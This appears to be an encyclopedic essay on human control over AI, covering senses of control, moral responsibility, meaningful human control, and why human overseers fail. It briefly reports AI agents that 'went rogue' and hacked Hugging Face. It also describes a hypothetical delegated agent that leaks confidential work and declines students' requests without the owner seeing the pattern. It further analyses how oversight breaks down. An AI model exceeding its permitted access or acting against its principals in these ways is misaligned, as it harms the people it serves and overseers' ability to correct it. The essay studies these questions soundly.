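# Human control over AI and the technologies it creates: the moral and philosophical question

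## What the question of human control asks

Human control over artificial intelligence is the principle that people should direct AI systems, be able to correct or stop them, and answer for what the systems do. People worried about losing control of machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and, at some stage, to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things), warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they want.

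By late 2026 governments had begun to demand human control over AI. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations should rally behind the rule that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The rule is easy to agree with, partly because "control" can mean several different things. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that even people who write at length about losing control of AI do not first establish what control is.

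### Four senses of control

Controlling something can mean causing what it does, being able to stop it, setting its goals, or having the authority to decide about it. These usually occur together. Someone who drives her own car to work has all four kinds of control, so she doesn't need to distinguish them.

In a rented office with a thermostat, four people could each fairly be said to control the heating, in different senses. On a January morning a clerk opens the window, and the room cools until the boiler fires. She caused that, but she didn't choose the temperature, has no key to the boiler room and has no say under the lease. The caretaker has the key and can shut the boiler down whenever he likes, but he didn't start it and wasn't consulted about how warm the office should be. The office manager chose the target temperature last autumn, without asking anyone, and the thermostat is still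 set to her 20 degrees. She is abroad today, though, and couldn't stop the boiler in an emergency. The lease gives the landlord the final say on heating, but he has never touched the thermostat and is unfamiliar with the boiler.

Academic fields have tended to settle on one or another of these senses. According to the survey by Chin and colleagues, military writers use "control" to mean a commander's authority over subordinate units, management scholars use it to mean the process by which managers make sure that staff carry out the strategy, and control engineers use it to mean adjusting an input so that an output behaves as desired. Chin and colleagues propose that being in control means being able to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to reach them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and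 the winner of an honest lottery did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

This definition shifts attention from the machine to the people around it. A society could command every one of its machines and still fail to get what it wants, if it lacked the other abilities it needed. But the definition leaves out the right to decide, so a burglar who sets goals and reliably achieves them would count as having control. People who insist on human control of AI usually want more than effectiveness. They hold that certain decisions belong to human beings, and often to particular people such as judges, doctors or elected ministers.

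With AI, people are especially likely to have the authority to stop a system but not the ability. Stopping it takes enough information to recognise the trouble, enough time to respond and a workable means of intervening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If a hospital ran its drug orders, staff rotas and patient records through one AI system, its directors would have every right to switch it off, but they might not dare to for fear of disrupting care.

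### Control and moral responsibility

Control matters morally largely because of its tie to responsibility. Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if she meets three conditions. She must be a moral agent, able to grasp moral reasons and act on them, and so able to deserve praise or blame. She must have had causal control, meaning that the outcome depended on what she freely did. And she must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing and what might come of it. Some lists divide these conditions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom to act as a separate condition, while the same encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats freedom and control as one condition and knowledge as the other.

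Causal control without moral agency is common. A toddler can start a fire, but most people wouldn't morally blame the toddler for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, normal adults count as moral agents, and most people think very young children and animals do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* suggests that the capacity for moral agency may come in degrees and that some animals may have a little of it. The distinction between causal control and moral agency matters for AI because some philosophers now argue that machines can have causal control over their own actions. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), a system has such control if the best explanation of its behaviour refers to its goals and its representations of the world, and if its behaviour varies systematically with them. Meeting this test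 would not be enough to make an AI system blameworthy, since a dog's movements also vary with what it sees and wants.

The knowledge condition is harder to apply than it looks, because a person can be to blame for not knowing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on the wall of a gym and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he caused the injury but seems to have an excuse. The excuse is weaker if he had thrown away the instruction booklet the gym gave him when it hired him, or had walked past a sign that explained what the button does. Most philosophers accept that blameworthy ignorance is not a full excuse, so a company that deploys an AI system without finding out how it behaves cannot fully excuse itself by saying it did not know.

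What a person ought to have known also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a piece of code that copies itself, onto the internet. It spread much faster than he had expected, and he could not stop it. He had caused the damage, but it was unclear whether he had been negligent, because hardly anyone had experience with worms at the time. Nobody would accept the same excuse from a programmer today. AI developers are somewhere between these two cases, and every published incident makes their ignorance harder to excuse.

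So far "responsible" has meant answering for something that has already happened, but it can also mean having a duty to do something. A doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drug, and the patient for taking it correctly, before anything has gone wrong. Philosophers call a duty attached to a role forward-looking (or prospective) responsibility. They distinguish it from backward-looking (retrospective) responsibility, which covers blame, punishment and making amends.

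*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what someone must answer for afterwards depends on what it was her job to guard against beforehand. What John must answer for therefore depends on whether learning about the equipment was part of his job. The principle is useful for AI because it lets people settle duties in advance, while they still have some control, instead of searching for a culprit after a harm. It may not always identify someone who can fairly bear the blame, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap.

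### From tool to agent

The simplest view is that AI is a tool and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the result. This view is adequate for some software. Simon (2026), in *Who's in charge here?*, reports that Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School describes a range from autocorrect, which is plainly a tool, to what he calls a full-fledged agent, with a name and a personality. For questions of control, an AI system's actions matter more than its personality. An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions of its own rather than just answering a question. It breaks the goal into steps, uses other software to carry them out and chooses the next step based on what happened.

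Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group head who lets an AI secretary agent manage her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal has a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students asking for supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. She cares a great deal about her students and would have objected had she seen the pattern, but it wasn't visible in any single refusal.

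A person using a hammer does not have this problem, because the hammer's effects follow from particular swings and the person can see where each blow lands. The head of the group set the secretary agent's goal and may revoke it at any time, so she has control in two of the four senses, but she did not choose the actions that hurt her students and did not know about them. She could know about them by approving every message herself, but then she would be doing the secretary's work again and would have no reason to use the agent.

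Managers have always given employees work they cannot watch, and they remain responsible for it. Delegating to an AI agent may be different because, as Baum and colleagues note, delegation to people relies on things an agent may lack. A human secretary has absorbed the habits of a profession and a particular office, and her manager can ask whether she understands why something matters and correct her if she does not. Such a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change how it behaves afterwards.

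Western law has a similar difficulty. It divides the world into things, which people own and which fall under property and product law, and persons, who have rights and duties. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues that autonomous AI fits neither category well. Product liability was not designed for software that independently negotiates contracts on someone's behalf. Making a system a legal person could let the people who profit from it avoid responsibility when it does harm, which critics call "responsibility laundering." That danger is a strong reason to keep a human answerable even where AI is not accurately described as a tool.

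### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators have their own vocabulary for where a person stands in relation to an automated system. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides, acts and registers the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. The mixed ancestry helps to explain why people use the phrase so loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual three positions:

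- A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect.
- A person *on the loop* watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong.
- A person *over the loop* sets the system's objectives and limits and reviews its overall performance.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sharpens the distinction between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop. When a person is in the loop, the process can't produce a decision without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, but she can divert it. The difference can look small. For example, a computer that acts only if a human approves has a human in the loop, while one that gives a human thirty seconds to object and then acts has a human on the loop. If the human falls asleep, the first computer does nothing, while the second goes ahead.

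One person can occupy several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the passenger overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The passenger is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. She can't intervene during emergency braking, but if the car let her adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, she influenced how it would respond. Baum and Laux count this as a form of being on the loop, while other writers call it "over the loop."

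The positions correspond roughly to three of the senses of control. The person in the loop is a necessary cause of the decision, the person on the loop can stop it, and the person over the loop sets the goals. None of them necessarily has authority. For example, a junior employee in the loop may press "approve" under orders. Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee much control of any sort. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow the example of an operator who is fully in the loop but decides nothing, because she pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. They instead judge control by whether the system responds to human reasons (tracking) and whether its results can be traced back to a person who understood it (tracing).

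### Three questions in one phrase

The call for human control conflates three questions, about what AI does, what AI makes, and where a society built around AI is heading. Answering one does not settle the others.

Control over what AI does is the most familiar kind. People have it if they can direct systems already at work, notice when they go wrong and intervene. Burnham's first proposed guardrail for an international agreement addresses this kind of control. Simon reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI presumably had the right to switch its agents off, but that did not prevent the intrusion. Nobody can yet promise that better methods will be ready in time. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, holds that current safety methods have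 "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The question of controlling what AI makes arises once AI systems design further technology, including their own successors. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote that AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and that there are signs this is speeding up development. Burnham read the passage aloud to the committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Institute called it highly uncertain how far the process will go, and whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Even an AI system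 that followed every instruction could hand its developers a design that none of them understood. They would have set the goal and could still refuse the design, but they would not know enough to judge whether they should.

In a looser sense, people can also have control over the direction of a whole society, and they can lose it without any single machine misbehaving. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and they mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. People still make the decisions in these cases, but the institutions become worse at doing what people want from them. Chin and colleagues also hold that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They add that control is always relative to someone and to some level, whether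 an individual, an organisation or humanity, so a company may be in control of a situation in which its customers are not. Burnham takes a position on who should have control when he says that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

Some social theorists doubt that anyone can control a society's direction. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue that social systems reproduce themselves by their own logic, so outsiders can disturb them but cannot direct them. On this view, human control at the largest scale is impossible, with or without AI. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, are very close to what they mean by indirect control. The reply seems right as far as it goes. Central banks do not dictate prices, but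 some steer inflation much better than others, and it makes sense to have a word for that difference.

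## When control counts as meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a campaign demand about weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) trace it in *Human-controllable AI* to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-profit group that presses governments to restrict arms. By 2014 it was a central theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

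Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven separate three of the objections that opponents raised to such weapons. One was that robots might fail to tell civilians from combatants, or to judge whether an attack is proportionate, as the laws of war require. Some opponents, including the Holy See, held that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, however competent the machine. Others feared that nobody could rightly be held responsible for an unlawful killing if a machine had picked the target. A demand for human control appealed to all three groups, so people who disagreed about what was wrong with the weapons could still sign the same statement.

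Article 36 reasoned from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a briefing paper for the 2016 round of talks, Roff and Moyes deliberately left open the wide range of cases between those extremes. They treat the concept as "a space for discussion and negotiation", and the word "meaningful" as a sign that states still have to define it together.

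The tactic brought some agreement. In 2019 the treaty's member states endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. But Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the consensus ends there, because even supporters of meaningful human control have not settled what it requires. Engineers need a definition they can design to. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, had already tried to supply one with a theory from which design requirements could follow. They drew on the philosophy of free will, where "control" already had a worked-out meaning.

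### Why presence and causation fall short

On their account, putting a person in the loop is not enough to give her meaningful control, because she may be able to influence only the least important parts of a process. For instance, a drone operator might choose the flight path while the software chooses the target. The person in the loop may also lack the information or the options to do anything useful.

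Making a real difference through deliberate action is not enough for meaningful control either. An officer who orders a launch contributes substantially to what follows. But she may be too exhausted to respond sensibly to new information, or she may have badly misjudged what the weapon can do. In either case, she lacks the kind of control that would make it fair to hold her responsible for the outcome.

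Some forms of civil liability require little more than a causal link, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that a government cannot settle who is responsible by appointing someone to take the blame. If the appointee lacked the relevant control, blaming her would be unfair, and prosecutors would struggle to convict her.

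### Guidance control

The theory they adapted is the account of guidance control that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. It is compatibilist, meaning that it allows people to be responsible for their actions even if every action has ordinary causes. This makes it a good fit for machines, because a compatibilist can ask whether the process that led to an outcome was of the right kind. If responsibility instead depends on a special human power to escape causal influence, as some philosophers hold, it might seem to vanish whenever a person hands a decision to a machine.

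Fischer and Ravizza call that process the "mechanism" behind an action. A person has guidance control only if the mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it enables her to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and to act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia might see an injured stranger in the street and know that she ought to help, but her phobia stops her from going outside, which gives her an excuse. The test concerns how a person's actual mechanism would work if the reasons were different. She need not be able to bring about those other circumstances.

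The mechanism must also be the person's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which requires her to recognize, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to her because of those effects. A victim of brainwashing fails this condition because somebody else installed the mechanism she acts on. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin satisfies it, because she chose to rely on a random procedure and can't shift responsibility to the coin.

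### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza developed their theory for a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by counting an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on philosophers of mind who hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. On their account, the mechanism includes software, sensors, operators and procedures, and both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions apply to it as a whole.

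Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. To make it precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick thought that a person knows something only if her belief follows the truth, so that she would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. A working thermometer stands in a similar relation to the temperature of a room. Tracking a reason has the same form. Take some relevant human reason R for a system to do A. Other things being equal, the system tracks R if both of these statements are true:

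- If R applied, the system would do A.
- If R did not apply, the system would not do A.

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a record of good results cannot establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures without error. It was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals even when its labels were correct.

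To be under meaningful human control, a weapon has to track both the facts and what its users have reason to do about them. If there were children near the target, it would register them, and it would hold fire if their presence gave its users reason to. Neither kind of tracking has to be perfect, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

Ownership of the mechanism becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers already used the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash that she was in no state to avoid: her responsibility traces back to the moment when she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. With an autonomous system the trail may pass through several people and machines. Control is meaningful only if the trail reaches at least one person, among those who design, deploy or operate the system, who

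- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits exactly but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The organisation as a whole has the knowledge and moral awareness that tracing requires, but no single member has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a failure of control even if nobody intended misuse.

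They also applied their theory to a dispute among weapons experts. Some, such as Peter Asaro, insisted that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control need not be close to the event in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a regulation can require a commander to make judgments that she is not able to make. She would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law on this particular battlefield, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software.

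People can have meaningful control over a technology and still use it badly. If a commander who wants a military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control. It tracks her reasons, even though they are bad, and the attack can be traced back to her.

### A car that obeys and still fails

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, applied the tracking condition to cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. Traffic psychologists already had a notion of control for such cars, based on John Michon's division of driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the pedals and wheel. As Mecacci and Santoni de Sio paraphrase it, a driver has control as long as the car responds to her at any of these levels. They find this notion not demanding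 enough, since a passenger who had only chosen the destination would count as controlling everything the car did on the way.

One account of meaningful human control starts from the fact that a single movement can serve many reasons. When a car steers right, the driver may intend to leave the motorway, get home, and go to bed early so as to do well at work the next day. Reasons close to the act, such as the intention to steer or brake, are *proximal*. The plans, values and social norms behind a whole course of action are *distal*. Distal reasons are usually more remote in time and more complex, and they shape behaviour through proximal ones. A reason is proximal or distal only relative to other reasons, so an engineer on Earth who wants a vehicle on Mars to steer away from a crater has a proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

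A car can respond to every proximal reason and still fail to track a distal one. Baum and colleagues describe a car that slows, merges and yields when it should, but does not track its driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. On a wet road at night, such a car might brake for every obstacle and give way to everyone with priority, but also move into every legal gap and drive at the speed limit all the way. The driver might get home early and unhurt. But if the car would have driven in exactly the same way had she been in a hurry and happy to take risks, her wish for safety made no difference to how it drove, so the car failed to track it.

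In 2016, a Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode hit a lorry crossing the road, and the car's driver died. The sensors had not recognised the lorry. Tesla held that the car had worked within its limits and that the driver should have been watching and ready to take over.

The tracing condition casts doubt on this defence. The driver may not have been properly trained to supervise a partly automated car, and may not have known how limited his ability to do so was. The name "Autopilot" may also have made him feel less responsible for the driving. More generally, the condition is not met if a manufacturer knows a system's limits but uses its terms and conditions to pass all responsibility to drivers who are unaware of those limits.

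The car tracked the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. By the standard for an ordinary car, he was in control. But he also intended to reach his destination alive, and the car failed to track that intention in two ways. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not detect that he was in no position to step in. If it had detected his state, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he failed to react to its warnings.

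Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control. Control in this sense does not require having one's hands on the wheel. A car that could have rescued the driver from his own inattention would have served his strongest wish when he was least able to act on it himself.

With AI agents, proximal and distal reasons conflict more easily, because many small actions add up. Baum and colleagues return to the researcher's secretary agent and imagine that it repeatedly forwards an unpublished manuscript, each time for a decent reason. After half a dozen such emails, confidential work is circulating more widely than her own confidentiality rule allows. She would not see the problem in any single action, as with the students whose requests the agent declined. Baum and colleagues conclude that she needs to spell out her distal reasons before the agent starts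 work.

### Whose reasons count

In the tracking condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the "relevant" reasons of human beings without specifying which human beings. The reasons might be the user's, the designer's or the legislature's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show why this matters with a story about two neighbours who drive home on the same foggy night. Lucy is driving when her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen. John, whose car is on autopilot, notices the wreck but is tired and wants to drive on. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and instructs him to put on a safety vest and help.

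Both cars act on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Lucy's car therefore puts her plan to get home safely above her intention to drive straight ahead, and John's puts a legal duty of rescue, which he would rather ignore, above his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not advocate cars like John's, and they note that a different rule could favour the driver's freedom. They leave it to citizens and policy-makers to decide which reasons should take priority.

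A theory of control can reasonably leave open how much the state may impose on motorists, because a definition that settled this would really be a political doctrine. But "the car is under meaningful human control" is then an incomplete statement, because it doesn't specify which human has control. The government could be satisfied that John's car meets this description, while John could object that he is not the one in control.

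A related dispute concerns what kind of reason a system should track. A *motivating* reason is a consideration that someone thinks she is acting on. A *normative* reason counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly discuss intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons, but Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that tracking must concern normative reasons. An addict with an irresistible craving has motivating reasons, because she wants the drug and knows how to get it. Theorists of guidance control say she is not in control, because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If the tracking condition is appealing because of their theory, it should refer to good reasons too.

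The argument is persuasive, but accepting it would require Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven to withdraw their verdict that the commander who deliberately uses an unlawful weapon has it under meaningful human control. She has a motivating reason to use it but no good reason, so on Veluwenkamp's reading the weapon fails the tracking condition. She would still be to blame, but only the tracing condition would explain why.

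*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a further difficulty with the case of a gambling addict who tells her self-driving car to take her to a casino, where she will lose her child's college fund. There are excellent reasons against the trip, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One answer, which Kozlovski takes from Siebert and colleagues, is for designers to decide in advance which kinds of reason a system may consider. A car could then ignore a passenger's motives for choosing a destination but still refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed. Veluwenkamp's position may not need this repair, because an adult's choice of where to go is itself a good reason to take her there. A car that tracked normative reasons properly would therefore not have to overrule her.

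Veluwenkamp also found a deeper problem. Some reasons essentially refer to the person who has them. For example, I should visit this woman in hospital because she is *my* mother. Philosophers call these reasons agent-relative. Agent-neutral reasons, such as the fact that an action would save a life, apply equally to everyone. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, a car that brakes to save a life tracks a reason that belongs just as much to the driver as to the designer or a passer-by, so we cannot work out who is responsible for the car from the fact that it tracks that reason.

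Baum and colleagues answer that a person's roles determine whose reasons count. The researcher with the secretary agent has a duty of confidentiality because she belongs to a particular institution, and a duty to make time for certain students because she supervises them. Confidentiality may ultimately have an agent-neutral justification, but it is part of the secretary agent's instructions because of her position. The agent therefore tracks *her* reasons, and she is the one who should answer for how it acts on them.

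This reply works well for the researcher, who has recognised roles, chose to delegate and gave the agent its instructions. It works less well for John, who did not set his car's priorities and could not override them. His role as a driver gives him a duty to stop at an accident, so the reason his car tracked was in one sense his. But if the car had pulled over clumsily and hit a cyclist, it would be harsh to hold him responsible on the ground that the car was carrying out his duty. Baum and colleagues therefore limit their claim to cases in which the system tracks the reasons of someone in a definite role. They also accept that roles can conflict. If a student urgently needs the researcher's time on the day her funder expects a report, the researcher has to decide which duty comes first.

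It is also unclear how much tracking contributes to this answer. If the researcher's role already determines that she must answer for the agent, she must do so regardless of what the agent tracks. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and to use tracking only to judge whether a system behaves as it should. The role-based reply is closer to this view than Baum and colleagues suggest.

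### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Even if everyone agreed on whose reasons to track, those reasons might not favour a single action. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither need be the better choice, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the right choice, but for most people torn between the two it would not. Further facts may not help, because there is no common unit for measuring the two lives.

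The same thing happens in decisions that people might want to delegate. Kozlovski imagines an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages and poor conditions. To choose between negotiating with them and punishing them, the officer would have to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could assign a number to each consideration and have a computer calculate the best response, but Kozlovski finds the idea absurd. The calculation would be precise only because the programmer had invented the unit.

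Kozlovski suspects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make this mistake when they rank reasons by proximity. That seems unfair, since they measure how closely a reason bears on a system's behaviour and do not claim to measure its importance. But the objection still holds, because a rule that puts distal reasons before proximal ones cannot be used to choose between two reasons at the same distance. For example, if a hospital has one organ and two suitable patients, the reasons for saving each are equally distal.

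The organ case also poses a problem for tracing. Suppose an AI system recommends giving the organ to patient A, and a doctor has to justify the decision to the family of patient B. If the system cites A's age, the doctor can explain why choosing A was acceptable, but not why A came before B, who had other considerations in his favour. Kozlovski adds that a doctor who sees that either choice would be reasonable may stop challenging the system's recommendations, and her decisions would gradually stop being her own.

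Underdetermination does not show that tracking is impossible. A doctor choosing between the two patients without a computer would also face reasons that don't settle the choice, and nobody would conclude that she had lost control of her decision. Kozlovski's cases do show that tracking has to mean something weaker than doing the one thing the reasons require. It has to mean that a system stays within the options the reasons permit, and changes course when a change in the reasons rules its choice out.

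Something else must then select among the permitted options. Kozlovski mentions several possibilities without endorsing any. Designers could make a vague standard precise enough to settle the choice. A person could commit to one of the options, which the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks gives that person a new reason to choose it. The system could also decline to recommend anything, although it would be of little use if such cases came up often.

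Fischer and Ravizza's condition of ownership suggests a test for choosing between these methods. Someone who knowingly tosses a coin owns the result, and a hospital board that knowingly adopted and published a rule for such cases would likewise own the rule's results. If an engineer had put the same rule in the software without telling anyone, the doctors and the board would be enforcing a choice they did not know anyone had made. Tracing should therefore also require someone to understand which decisions the reasons leave open, as well as what the system can do.

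### Whether the term is too vague

Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and has not entered international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous. That criticism may have other motives, since according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, the United States and several other influential countries fear that the idea would invite scrutiny of their existing military arrangements. But academics with no such interest, including Scott Robbins and Jovana Davidovic, also find the concept vague or contested, according to Kozlovski.

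Liu and Xu recount that Robbins analyzed the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word. The analysis suggests that its meaning is not obvious. When a company filters job applications with AI, for instance, the "human" in control might be the recruiter who accepts the shortlist, the engineer who chose the training data or the legislator who allowed such filters. The applicant also has an interest in control, at least enough to know what the filter responds to. A company can satisfy one reading of the phrase while neglecting all the others.

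Davidovic complains that people demand meaningful human control without saying what it is for. The purpose affects what kind of control is needed. If the purpose is accuracy, a person should be involved wherever that reduces errors, and for some tasks it may not. If the purpose is to respect the dignity of someone whose life is at stake, a person may have to make the final decision even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. If the purpose is to let prisoners challenge parole decisions, control by a well-informed official will not be enough, because the prisoners themselves need an explanation they can dispute.

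Roff and Moyes could reply that they left the term "meaningful human control" open to get governments talking, but still gave it some content. Project Ploughshares reports that they listed what such control depends on: predictable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, a chance to intervene in time and a mechanism for accountability. Vague standards can also work well in practice. The law of negligence requires "reasonable care", and courts have given the phrase content case by case. But the comparison helps only if some body has the authority to decide cases about meaningful human control, and no court yet decides such cases.

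Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a better answer to Davidovic, because they state the purpose of their version of control, which is to avoid unreasonable risks and ensure that a human remains responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that a system can meet the two conditions to varying degrees, so an engineer can compare designs. Baum and colleagues also regard safety as the main task, and describe it as closing *control gaps*, in which a system carries more risk than is morally acceptable.

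Someone who wants human control for the sake of dignity will still find the theory inadequate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a future weapon could choose its own targets and remain under meaningful human control if it tracked the right reasons and its commander understood it. A machine would still have selected the person who died, which is what the Holy See objected to.

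## Whether a human overseer is really in control

Few laws require tracking or tracing. Most that call for human control require only that a person watch the system and correct it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do this. Policymakers still favor human oversight, which Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in a wave of state legislation.

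### The overseer's four tasks

Human oversight means supervising a running AI system so that a person can correct or stop it. The overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what is happening, judge whether the system is mistaken, and intervene in time. Failing at any one of these tasks is enough to let the harm happen. If she succeeded at each task nine times in ten, and her failures were independent, she would complete all four only about two times in three.

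An overseer may miss a problem because, as Baum and colleagues put it, attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. Someone who has watched a system get 500 cases right has reasonably learned that checking the next one closely is probably a waste of effort. With AI agents, there may also be little for the overseer to see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who review only an AI system's outputs will not reliably catch its errors. Testing an agent before release doesn't remove the problem, because developers build agents to be flexible and so can't list everything one might do.

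A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system reports or recommends. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses software that checks prescriptions. If she misses a tenfold overdose because the software gave no warning and she didn't check for herself, she makes an error of omission. If she approves penicillin because the software recommends it, although the chart in front of her records an allergy, she makes an error of commission.

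Green reports that automation bias persists after training, and that explaining an algorithm's output does not reliably help people oversee the algorithm. People also override algorithms that are right. Telling the pharmacist to be more sceptical might therefore just replace one kind of mistake with another.

Overseers can fail to understand an AI's work even when they try hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that did software tasks for them. They tested the code and looked over its results, but they did not run the check that could have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied substantially from task to task, while their confidence stayed the same. For example, if a payroll program goes wrong only in February of a leap year, an overseer can test it on all the other months and become more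 and more sure that it works.

The sample is small, but the result undermines two common checks on overseers. Asking an overseer whether she ran the tests, or whether she feels confident in the code, gives a manager little evidence of whether she would have found a fault.

An overseer can stop an AI agent from doing further harm, but she may not be able to undo harm it has already done. If she sees at 11:00 that the agent emailed a confidential file at 10:59, she can stop the agent, but she can't get the file back.

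### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have studied judgement far more than the other three tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

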